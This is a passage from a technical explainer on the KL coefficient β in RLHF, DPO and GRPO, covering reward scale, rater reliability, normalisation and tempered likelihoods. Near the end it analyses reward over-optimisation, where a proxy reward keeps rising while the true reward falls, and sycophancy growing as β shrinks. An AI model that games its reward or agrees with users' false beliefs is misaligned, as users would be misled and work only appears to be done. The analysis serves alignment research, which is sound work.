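| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The theory requires a coefficient of 1. In the other rows, Xiao and colleagues treat the reward divided by β as a better estimate of the true reward and match the model to that estimate.

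The method reduced the mismatch in every row, but a large mismatch remained. A model that was certain of a response with only a 21% chance under the reward model would score 1.57. The method also had side effects. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, average response length grew from 108 tokens to 254, and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new objective rewards entropy.

Critics of the goal can say that an assistant should give the best answer even when raters disagree. If 75% of raters recognise the correct solution to an equation, a matched model gives the wrong one a quarter of the time. Xiao and colleagues partly accept this, since they ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. But the two kinds of prompt then need different coefficients, and a training run normally has one. Even on questions of taste, a model that tells the restaurant "about three in four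 customers would choose the vegan dish" is more useful than one that names the vegan dish three times in four.

Matching also depends on how we count responses. Pitis describes a model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. If probability is proportional to the exponential of reward, the paraphrased answer gets 91% of the probability and the distinct answer gets 9%. A model trained to match preferences would therefore favour opinions that people can phrase in many ways.

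### What β means in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model to the raters' choices without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that for a long time researchers rarely trained directly on feedback, until fine-tuning of language models revived the idea. Developers can evaluate a separate reward model on its own, which is an advantage over DPO.

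In the tilted posterior, the reward gap between two responses equals β times the change in the model's log-odds. DPO puts this expression for the gap into the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1, which gives

raters' log-odds of A over B = β × (change in the model's log-odds of A over B)

where the change is relative to the reference model. DPO adjusts the language model until this equation fits the labels as well as possible. A perfect fit to a 75% preference changes the model's log-odds by 1.10/β, which is 11 nats at β = 0.1.

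Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum as DPO when the reward model fits the raters' log-odds exactly. But developers who train a reward model can multiply its scores by any number before the second stage, which changes what a given β means. DPO has no such step, so its unit of reward is the raters' log-odds, and β = 0.1 means that the model should move by ten times those log-odds. The count of ten raters therefore applies to DPO without adjustment for scale.

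In 2023, Azar and colleagues pointed out a serious drawback of using log-odds as the unit. If every rater prefers A, the log-odds are infinite, and dividing them by any β leaves them infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the probability of B goes to zero, however strongly the reference model favours B and however large β is. Azar and colleagues proposed using the preference probability instead, since it can't exceed 1. The table compares the two rules for a choice between two responses that appear equally often in the data.

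| Share preferring A | Change in log-odds under DPO, β = 0.1 | Change under Azar and colleagues' rule, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 99.9% | 69 nats | 4.99 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 5 nats |

Unanimity is common because many preference datasets contain only one label for each pair, and a single label is always unanimous. The model's log-odds stay finite because one network has to fit thousands of pairs at once and training stops after a limited number of steps, neither of which depends on β. A separate reward model has the same infinite target, but Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit such preferences. The reward gap then stays finite, and β can restrain the policy.

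An explicit assumption about rater error would also remove the infinity, because one vote from a fallible person is finite evidence. If a developer assumes that one label in ten is wrong, no label can support odds of more than 9 to 1, so the change in the model's log-odds can't exceed 2.2/β. In this case, β can't limit anything without a claim about how reliable the raters are.

### When κ is wrong

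Ghosal and colleagues tested what happens when a system misjudges how reliable people are. They simulated people giving feedback in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The system used Bayes's rule to work out which of 1,000 candidate rewards the feedback supported. In one condition it assumed κ = 1. In another it first estimated κ from the simulated person's feedback on four rewards that it already knew. When the feedback was very noisy, the system that estimated κ found much better rewards than the one that assumed κ = 1, and did about as well as a system that knew the true κ.

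Overestimating κ did a lot of harm, while underestimating it did little. If people never make mistakes, the true reward is among the best explanations of their choices at any assumed κ, so assuming a low value only makes the inference less confident. If someone does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed κ rises. For example, if a person picks a response that is worse by 1 unit of reward, the true reward gives that choice a 27% chance at κ = 1 but only a 0.7% chance at κ = 5. A single mistake therefore does limited damage at the lower value but nearly rules out the true reward at the higher one.

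This doesn't carry over directly to the κ in a reward model, because Ghosal and colleagues fixed the list of candidate rewards in advance. The scale of a neural reward model is learned in training, so if a developer assumes twice the κ, the fitted rewards come out half as large. In RLHF, the closer counterpart of their overconfident system is a small β. If the reward ranks two responses the wrong way round by a gap of Δ, the better one loses Δ/β nats of log-odds against the other, so its odds fall exponentially in 1/β. By analogy, a developer who is unsure should err towards a larger β. The experiments support this advice only indirectly, since they involved no language models.

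In their small study with real people, seven users gave comparisons and demonstrations in the same kind of grid world, with slippery controls that made demonstrating harder. Estimating κ for each type of feedback improved learning from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A single number for noise can't represent every kind of mistake: in simulations with systematic biases, fitting κ helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were over-optimistic about how their actions would turn out.

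### A different κ for every comparison

Reliability varies within a dataset too. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists factors that may affect feedback quality, including the task, the stage of training, and the rater's knowledge, personality and mental effort. Pooling raters with different reliability loses information. If half the raters choose the better response 95% of the time and the other half choose at random, the pooled preference is 72.5%, with log-odds of 0.97. The careful half alone would give log-odds of 2.94. Lowering β to about a third for the whole run would make up for the weaker signal on this pair, but it would also triple the weight of pairs on which every rater was careful.

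*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each comparison its own κ. A language model judge estimates the probability that the rater's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as believing that a detailed story is more probable than the same story with fewer details. κ moves towards 0 as this estimate rises and towards 1 as it falls. The judge assesses the chosen response as well as the question, so a rater who answers a trick question correctly keeps full weight.

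They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on those preferences and used it to train a language model.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed κ | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a κ for each comparison | 67.6% |

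The fixed values of κ ranged from 0.1 to 1, and all of them failed. When the biased answer wins three votes to one, it gets the higher reward at any fixed κ, and changing κ alters only the size of the gap. Changing β likewise rescales every reward gap without reversing any. Varying κ between comparisons can change which answer gets the higher reward. In the three-to-one case, the correct answer gets it whenever the κ on its vote is more than three times the κ on the others, which follows from the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss at a gap of zero.

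The method depends on knowing which votes to distrust. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its estimates for those types. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. The trained model gained more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-κ baseline on the 21 types where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but at most one point on the four where it was below 55%. The raters' errors were also of known kinds, and the questions had known answers. When a question has no known answer, a judge that marks a preference as biased may be overruling a rater who simply disagrees, which Horter and colleagues acknowledge as a risk of paternalism.

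## Why does a value such as 0.05 mean nothing until the reward's scale is fixed?

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to settings for reinforcement learning, lists 0.05 as a moderate KL coefficient and a good starting point, without specifying a reward scale. The coefficient, β, is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. A penalty of 0.05 per nat is large if responses differ in reward by hundredths and negligible if they differ by tens.

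### Two changes that leave the optimum alone

Suppose we add a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt. The weights in the tilted posterior become

exp((r + c)/β) = exp(c/β) × exp(r/β)

and the common factor exp(c/β) cancels when we divide by Z. Each prompt can have its own constant. This is fortunate, because raters compare responses to the same prompt and so never provide the information that would fix it. A reward model can score every answer to one question near 10 and every answer to another near −3 without affecting the optimum. The constant does have to apply to the whole response. If we add it to every token instead, longer responses collect more of it, and the optimum changes.

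Now suppose we multiply every reward by a positive number k, and multiply β by k as well. Then

kr/(kβ) = r/β

and the posterior is unchanged. The whole objective has been scaled by k, which doesn't move its maximum. It does make the gradient k times larger, so two equivalent settings can train at different speeds. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely removes this difference by dividing each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

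Unlike the additive constant, k has to be the same for every prompt. If rewards double on only one prompt, the evidence doubles only there.

Pitis reaches the same conclusion from the axioms of choice. He proves that a rational agent of a certain kind has some positive temperature, but no axiom determines its value. He starts from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the standard numerical measure of preferences under risk, which is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Because preferences don't fix the unit of utility, they can't fix a temperature expressed in that unit. Choice data can't fix it either, for the same reason that they can't separate κ from the reward's scale. He concludes that claims about the right temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale, and that sweeping both temperature and scale is redundant. For example, a developer who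 tries five coefficients, each double the last, with five reward multipliers spaced the same way, trains 25 models but tests only nine distinct ratios of coefficient to multiplier.

The Gaussian formulas for the tilted posterior show how much the scale matters at β = 0.05.

| Reward scale σ_r | β/σ_r | Gain in mean reward (standard deviations) | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
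| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 200 |

The same coefficient barely moves the model in the first row. In the last row, an extrapolation, it hardly restrains the model at all.

### Where the scale of a learned reward comes from

A learned reward starts out in units of the raters' log-odds. DPO keeps those units throughout, but training a separate reward model can stretch them. For a pair in which the chosen response scores g higher than the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), which falls as g grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. Once the reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, enlarging every gap always lowers the loss further, and the data set no limit on this. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore rank responses identically and still need different coefficients. If the gaps have doubled between them, a coefficient of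 0.05 on the later checkpoint has the same effect as 0.025 on the earlier one.

Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass through the labels to avoid overfitting, which also limited this growth. They also normalised the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from their dataset and responses from the reference model. Normalising mattered most when they collected labels during training, because they then retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random final layer. Without it, the same β could have meant something different after each retraining.

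Setting the reward's mean to 0 doesn't change the optimum, but setting its variance to 1 defines the unit of β. The unit is still slightly ambiguous, because the variance is computed over all prompts together. Part of it comes from differences between prompts, since some have responses that all score high and others have responses that all score low. These differences don't affect the posterior. If they account for half the variance, the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt is 0.71, and a β of 0.05 is 0.07 of that standard deviation.

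Touvron and colleagues, who trained Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, combined two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, that each gave a score between 0 and 1. They converted the scores to log-odds with the logit function, then whitened them (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation), partly to balance the reward against the KL penalty. The logit changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their overall scale. On the probability scale, the step from 0.5 to 0.9 is more than four times as large as the step from 0.9 to 0.99, but in log-odds the two steps are 2.2 and 2.4. Changing β can't reproduce this, because β rescales every gap equally.

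Whitening can also happen inside the reinforcement learning algorithm. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, notes that many implementations of PPO whiten the advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than expected, because it makes training more stable. Whether this changes the meaning of β depends on whether the whitening comes before or after the KL penalty is subtracted. Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward before passing the result to PPO, so dividing by a standard deviation rescales both terms equally and leaves the optimum unchanged. If a developer whitens the reward first and subtracts the penalty afterwards, the division rescales only the reward. With a reward whose standard deviation is 4, a β of 0.05 then acts like 0.2 on the original scale.

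### Pass/fail rewards

The scale is a convention even for a verifiable reward. If a checker returns +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, instead of 1 and 0, the gap between them doubles, so β = 0.05 has the same effect that β = 0.025 had on the original scale.

If passing responses earn a reward 1 higher than failing ones, raising a prompt's pass rate from 1% to 50% multiplies its odds of passing by 99. That requires exp(1/β) = 99, so β is about 0.22. Dymetman's formulas give the pass rate for other coefficients.

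| β | Factor on the odds of passing | Pass rate, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.22 | about 99 | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10^10 | over 99.9999% |

Nearly all the change in the target happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and lowering β further has almost no effect on it. At β = 0.04, even a prompt that the reference model passes once in a billion attempts would have a pass rate of about 99% at the optimum. The settings in a sweep from 0.05 down to 0.001 therefore have practically the same optimum on most prompts, so any differences between the runs come from the course of training.

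### GRPO gives each prompt its own coefficient

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ. The KL penalty stays outside the division. For a large group, the objective on one prompt is therefore

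(E[r] − μ)/σ − β KL = (1/σ) × (E[r] − μ − βσ KL)

The constant μ and the overall factor 1/σ don't affect which model is best for this prompt, so the optimum is the same as for the raw reward with a coefficient of βσ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call βσ the effective regularisation constant.

Dividing by σ makes the reward's units irrelevant, because doubling every reward also doubles σ. With groups of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 whether they differ by 0.01 or by 100. But GRPO replaces the shared unit with a separate one for each prompt, σ, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a pass/fail reward with pass rate p.

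| Pass rate | σ | Effective coefficient at β = 0.05 | Nats added to the log-odds of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.015 | 67 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 201 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.0016 | 633 |

The effective coefficient is about five times smaller at a pass rate of 1% than at 50%. It is also small on very easy prompts, because σ is the same at 99% as at 1%. Since σ depends on the current model, the coefficient changes during training. On a prompt that starts at 1%, it rises fivefold as the pass rate climbs to 50%, then falls as the pass rate approaches 100%. Vojnovic and Yun observe that the penalty has the least effect when the model concentrates on a single output, which is when a developer worried about lost variety would most want it.

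These figures assume a large group, but real groups are small. If the model passes a prompt 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group of eight usually fail, and the reward then has no effect on the update. When one attempt does succeed, σ is √7/8, or 0.33, instead of 0.10. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact average update for any group size. Comparing it with the update from the raw reward gives the effective coefficient when the penalty applies to every group.

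| Group size | Effective coefficient at a 1% pass rate | At a 50% pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.38β | 0.54β | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.27β | 0.52β | 1.9 |
| 64 | 0.15β | 0.50β | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.10β | 0.50β | 5.0 |

In a typical run with groups of 8 or 16, the coefficient varies by less than a factor of two between hard and medium prompts. Group size, which developers usually choose for its effect on noise and compute, also changes what β means.

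Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. In those groups the KL penalty is the only term that acts on the model, unless the trainer discards them, as a variant called DAPO does.

### The same coefficient with four different targets

Mroueh analyses an idealised version of GRPO with pass/fail rewards, in which each training round finds the exact optimum using the σ of the previous round's model. After each round, the odds of passing are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(βσ)). He proves that any pass rate at which this process settles is higher than the reference model's.

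GRPO's penalty differs from the KL divergence too. For each sampled response, it uses an expression that equals the KL divergence on average when the samples come from the current model. Training follows the gradient, however, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient is the one for the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples. The optimum is then no longer the tilted posterior. In the large-group limit, each response's probability satisfies

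π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − μ)/(βσ))

where μ and σ describe the rewards of the final model. This function grows faster than an exponential and has no finite limit as (r − μ)/(βσ) approaches 1.

We can compare the effects of the division and the penalty at β = 1 on a prompt with a 1% reference pass rate.

| | KL divergence as penalty | GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2.7% | 10% |
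| Reward divided by σ | 15% | 51% |

The table shows the pass rate at which a large-group run would settle if it moved gradually from the reference model and kept σ up to date. The 15% depends on those assumptions. In Mroueh's rounds, σ stays at its initial value of 0.10 throughout the first round, and the pass rate jumps to 99.6%. σ is then so small that the next round pushes the pass rate even higher.

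At the coefficients people use, these differences mostly disappear because all four targets are close to 100%. For GRPO with its own penalty, Vojnovic and Yun prove that the pass rate at the optimum is at least 1/(1 + β²) on any two-answer question where the reference model gives the right answer a nonzero probability. At β = 0.04, which was then the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, this minimum is 99.8%. They suggest that at such values the result may depend almost entirely on the reward.

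### Should the division stay?

Zichen Liu and colleagues removed the division in 2025, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. They argued that the division introduces a difficulty bias by giving too much weight to prompts on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. Bay and Yearick calculate that on their maths problems, these extreme prompts supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. Thinking Machines' code omits the division for the same reason. Without the division, β again has the same meaning on every prompt.

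There is also an argument for the division. In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculate how far the optimum lies from the starting model when the tilt is weak. With the raw reward, the divergence is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), so at the same β a prompt with a 50% pass rate can move 25 times as far as one with a 1% pass rate. With the normalised reward, it is about 1/(2β²) on every prompt, which seems fairer to hard prompts. But the approximation holds only for large β. At β = 0.05 it gives 200 nats, but reaching a perfect pass rate takes at most 0.7 nats on the 50% prompt and 4.6 on the 1% prompt. The stronger practical argument for the division is that it speeds up learning on hard prompts. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

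Experiments with pass/fail rewards have found little difference in accuracy with and without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on four competition benchmarks. Its average single-attempt accuracy was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants on a 1-billion-parameter model over 80 training steps. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division and also changes how the loss accounts for length, scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gap between the two methods is about the size of the variation between runs.

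The effective coefficient may still matter in other settings. When β is too small to limit the optimum, multiplying it by σ can't change much. Dividing by σ matters more when rewards are graded or noisy, because it makes small differences between nearly equal responses count as much as large ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated that, with rewards designed to encourage diverse answers, the division would shift the final balance between answers by up to 0.19. A trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of that prediction.

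A compromise is to divide by a standard deviation that all prompts share. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, using a running average over questions. The results differed from those with GRPO's scale by no more than the variation between seeds. The paper uses no KL penalty, because its training target already includes the frozen model's answer. If one were added, every question would have the same effective coefficient at any given time, but that coefficient would drift as the running average changed.

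### Summed or averaged KL

The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, but some training code reports or penalises the average per token instead. If a response has T tokens, the average is KL/T, and the objective becomes

E[r] − β KL/T

which has the same optimum as a summed penalty with a coefficient of β/T. For responses of 1,000 tokens, β = 0.05 then acts like 0.00005.

When response lengths vary, averaging also gives the model an incentive to write more. A response that departs from the reference model by 20 nats loses 0.01 in reward if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. The model can reduce the penalty by adding text that the reference model would also have written.

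GRPO complicates this further because it also averages the reward term over tokens. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the average divides the reward's contribution to the gradient by T. If the penalty is also averaged over tokens, the two divisions cancel and the effective coefficient is still β. But papers don't always write out the penalty's average. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), for instance, writes the reward term as an average over tokens and puts β times the KL divergence outside that average. If we read this as the divergence of the whole response, the penalty counts T times as much as it would if it were averaged.

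| Reward term | KL term | Effective coefficient | At β = 0.05 and T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Summed | β | 0.05 |
| Whole response | Averaged | β/T | 0.00005 |
| Averaged | Averaged | β | 0.05 |
| Averaged | Summed | βT | 50 |

The lowest and highest values in the last column differ by a factor of a million. (The table leaves out the division by σ, which multiplies every entry by the same amount on a given prompt.)

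Thinking Machines' code uses another form of the penalty. It adjusts each token's advantage by β times the difference between the average log-ratio and that token's own log-ratio. This penalises a token for its own departure from the reference model but not for the departures it leads to later in the response, whereas a penalty on the whole response covers both. The tutorial describes coefficients of 0.1 and above as strong and warns that they may slow improvement. Its examples use rewards of 0 and 1. With those rewards, a coefficient of 0.1 on the summed KL would still allow a pass rate of 99.6% on a prompt that starts at 1%. "Strong" may be a fair description of how that code behaves, but it doesn't apply to code that penalises the whole response.

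### What makes two coefficients comparable

To compare coefficients from different projects, a reader needs β/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. For pass/fail rewards, the reference model's pass rate is more useful because it determines the whole reward distribution. GRPO's normalisation already divides the reward by σ, but this σ depends on the current model, and the reader still needs the group size. The reader also needs to know whether the KL term is the KL divergence or GRPO's substitute, whether the code sums or averages it, and whether it is applied before or after any whitening.

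Suppose one project reports β = 0.02 with a reward normalised to σ_r = 1 and a KL summed over tokens. Another reports β = 0.5, but its reward has a standard deviation of 5 and its code averages the KL over responses of 200 tokens. On the first project's scale, the second coefficient is 0.5/(200 × 5) = 0.0005, which is 40 times smaller than the first even though the reported value is 25 times larger.

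The KL divergence at the end of training is also worth reporting, in nats per response and with the average response length. It doesn't depend on the reward's units, so some developers choose a KL target and adjust β during training to meet it. It also helps show whether a fixed β limited the run. Under the Gaussian formula, the optimum is 1,250 nats from the reference model in the first project and 2 million in the second. If both runs ended at 15 nats, β limited neither run.

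## How much should the evidence count if the reward may be wrong?

A statistician who suspects a model is wrong can reduce the data's influence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. The evidence weight 1/β is the same kind of power, but typical RLHF settings put it well above 1.

### Tempered likelihoods

Suppose a clerk enters each of 50 observations twice. A statistician who doesn't know this treats them as 100 observations, which squares the likelihood and makes the posterior too confident. Raising the squared likelihood to the power 1/2 corrects the mistake. A likelihood raised to a power in this way is called a tempered likelihood.

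Tempering can also help when the error is more complex. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen applied ordinary linear regression, which assumes that every observation is equally noisy, to data where the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables instead of settling on a good one. They raised the likelihood to a power, which they called the learning rate, and proposed SafeBayes, which chooses this exponent by testing how well the resulting posteriors predict each observation from earlier ones. SafeBayes tends to choose small exponents when the standard posterior fails to concentrate.

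Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that a valid update doesn't need a likelihood at all. Any loss function can connect the data to the prior, through

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

where w is a positive weight. Ordinary Bayesian inference is the case where w is 1 and the loss is the negative log-probability of the data. This posterior also minimises w times the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. If we set the loss to −r and w to 1/β, that is the RLHF objective divided by −β, so the tilted posterior is an update of this kind.

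The framework does not specify how to choose w. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if w is calibrated against the prior. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) lists several ways to do this, including subjective judgment and treating w as another unknown with its own loss. The method it proposes matches the posterior's information to that of a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the observations. Like SafeBayes, this method requires repeated observations of the thing being modelled. The closest counterpart in RLHF is to train models at several KL coefficients and ask people to judge the results.

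When the reward is in units of the raters' log-odds, β = 0.1 raises the evidence to the tenth power. A statistician worried about misspecification would choose a β above 1 to give the evidence less weight. Developers have a reason to choose a β below 1, because they usually want the model to give the best response, while a statistician wants to report how uncertain the answer is. But a large exponent strengthens the reward's mistakes as much as its correct judgments.

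In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that policy optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. Some of these errors remain however many labels a developer collects. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, and this ranking can contradict a direct comparison. Suppose 55% of people prefer B to A, but 90% prefer A to a third response C, and only 60% prefer B to C. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted reward puts A above B by 0.29. At β = 1, this gap multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.3. At β = 0.1 the factor is 19, and at β = 0.02 it is about 2 million.

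### Proxy and gold rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model optimises an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then trained a language model against each proxy with PPO and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

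The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. They fitted the gold reward with

gold reward = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. (They write α and β for these constants, and their β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The derivative is a − b log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward at this peak is bd, and the whole gain has gone by the time the KL divergence is e², or 7.4, times its value at the peak.

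As the proxies grew larger, b fell smoothly while a stayed almost constant. The table uses illustrative values with a = 1 to show how much b matters. Its last column gives the β that would put the optimum at the peak if the proxy's rewards were Gaussian with σ_r = 1.

| b | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) | β for an optimum at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
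| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 | 0.07 |

Reducing b from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies the useful KL divergence by 14 and divides the corresponding β by almost four. A coefficient that suits one reward model may therefore be much too small for a slightly worse one, even if their rewards have the same scale.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error, the first of which is random error in the scores. If gold rewards have variance σ² and independent Gaussian errors add variance τ², each extra unit of proxy reward brings only σ²/(σ² + τ²) units of gold reward on average. A developer can correct for this by dividing β by that fraction, so if half the variance is error, β should double. The correction is unnecessary if the reward model has already shrunk its uncertain scores towards the average. With random error alone, gold reward would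 keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to the second kind of error, which appears when training moves the language model outside the range of responses the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

They also varied the KL coefficient, using a proxy reward model and a language model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at a given KL divergence did not measurably change. A larger coefficient made the run level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. Runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but not a higher gold reward. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, but warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

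In this experiment, the quality of the reward model determined the curve, and β determined how far the model went along it. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Collecting new labels during training might help more than adjusting β. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of bd log k. For b = 0.4 and the peak distance in the table, four rounds would add 2.5 to a gold reward of 1.8. This prediction assumes that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

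The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### How much KL a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but found no simple law for how a and b depended on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one for the best achievable gain. In its model, gold rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A data set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and nothing is known about any others. The best possible policy therefore chooses the best of the responses it has information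 about. The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Combining this with the square-root limit on reward at a given KL divergence K gives

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the proportion of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the bound stops rising, and further KL divergence risks over-optimisation without raising the best possible gain.

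The Gaussian formula for the tilted posterior converts this KL budget into a coefficient. The table uses p = 1, the most generous case.

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful KL (nats) | β with that KL at the optimum, for σ_r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 0.21 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 0.19 |

Five hundred times as much data justifies lowering β by only about 27%. Both values are far above the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used.

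To test the law, the paper used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward each proxy could support grew roughly as √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noiseless. The fit was slightly looser when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well in several cases, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments did not train a policy or use human raters, and their response pools could reach at most 9 nats, which is less than the theory allows for the larger data sets.

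### Errors that favour a trait

Errors in a reward can also consistently favor one kind of response. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how such an error grows as β falls. They divide the responses to a prompt into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it, and average exp(r/β) over each group under the reference model. The odds of agreement under the tilted posterior are the reference model's odds multiplied by the ratio of the agreeing group's average to the correcting group's.

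If the rewards in both groups are Gaussian with the same spread, and agreeing responses score δ higher on average, the ratio is exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and δ is 0.1.

| β | Factor on the odds of agreeing | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% |

A bias that barely matters at β = 1 determines nearly every answer at β = 0.02. It has less effect on prompts where the reference model is already almost certain to correct the user, because the odds of not correcting are very low and multiplying them by the same factor changes the probability less. If the two groups' rewards have different variances, the difference divided by 2β² is also added to the log odds, and this term outweighs the difference in means once β is small enough.

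Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's incorrect belief to each, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n sampling to an instruction-tuned model. As n rose, agreement became more common on prompts where it earned a higher reward and less common on the others. These results support the predicted direction of change, but they don't test the exponential because the experiment varied n rather than β.

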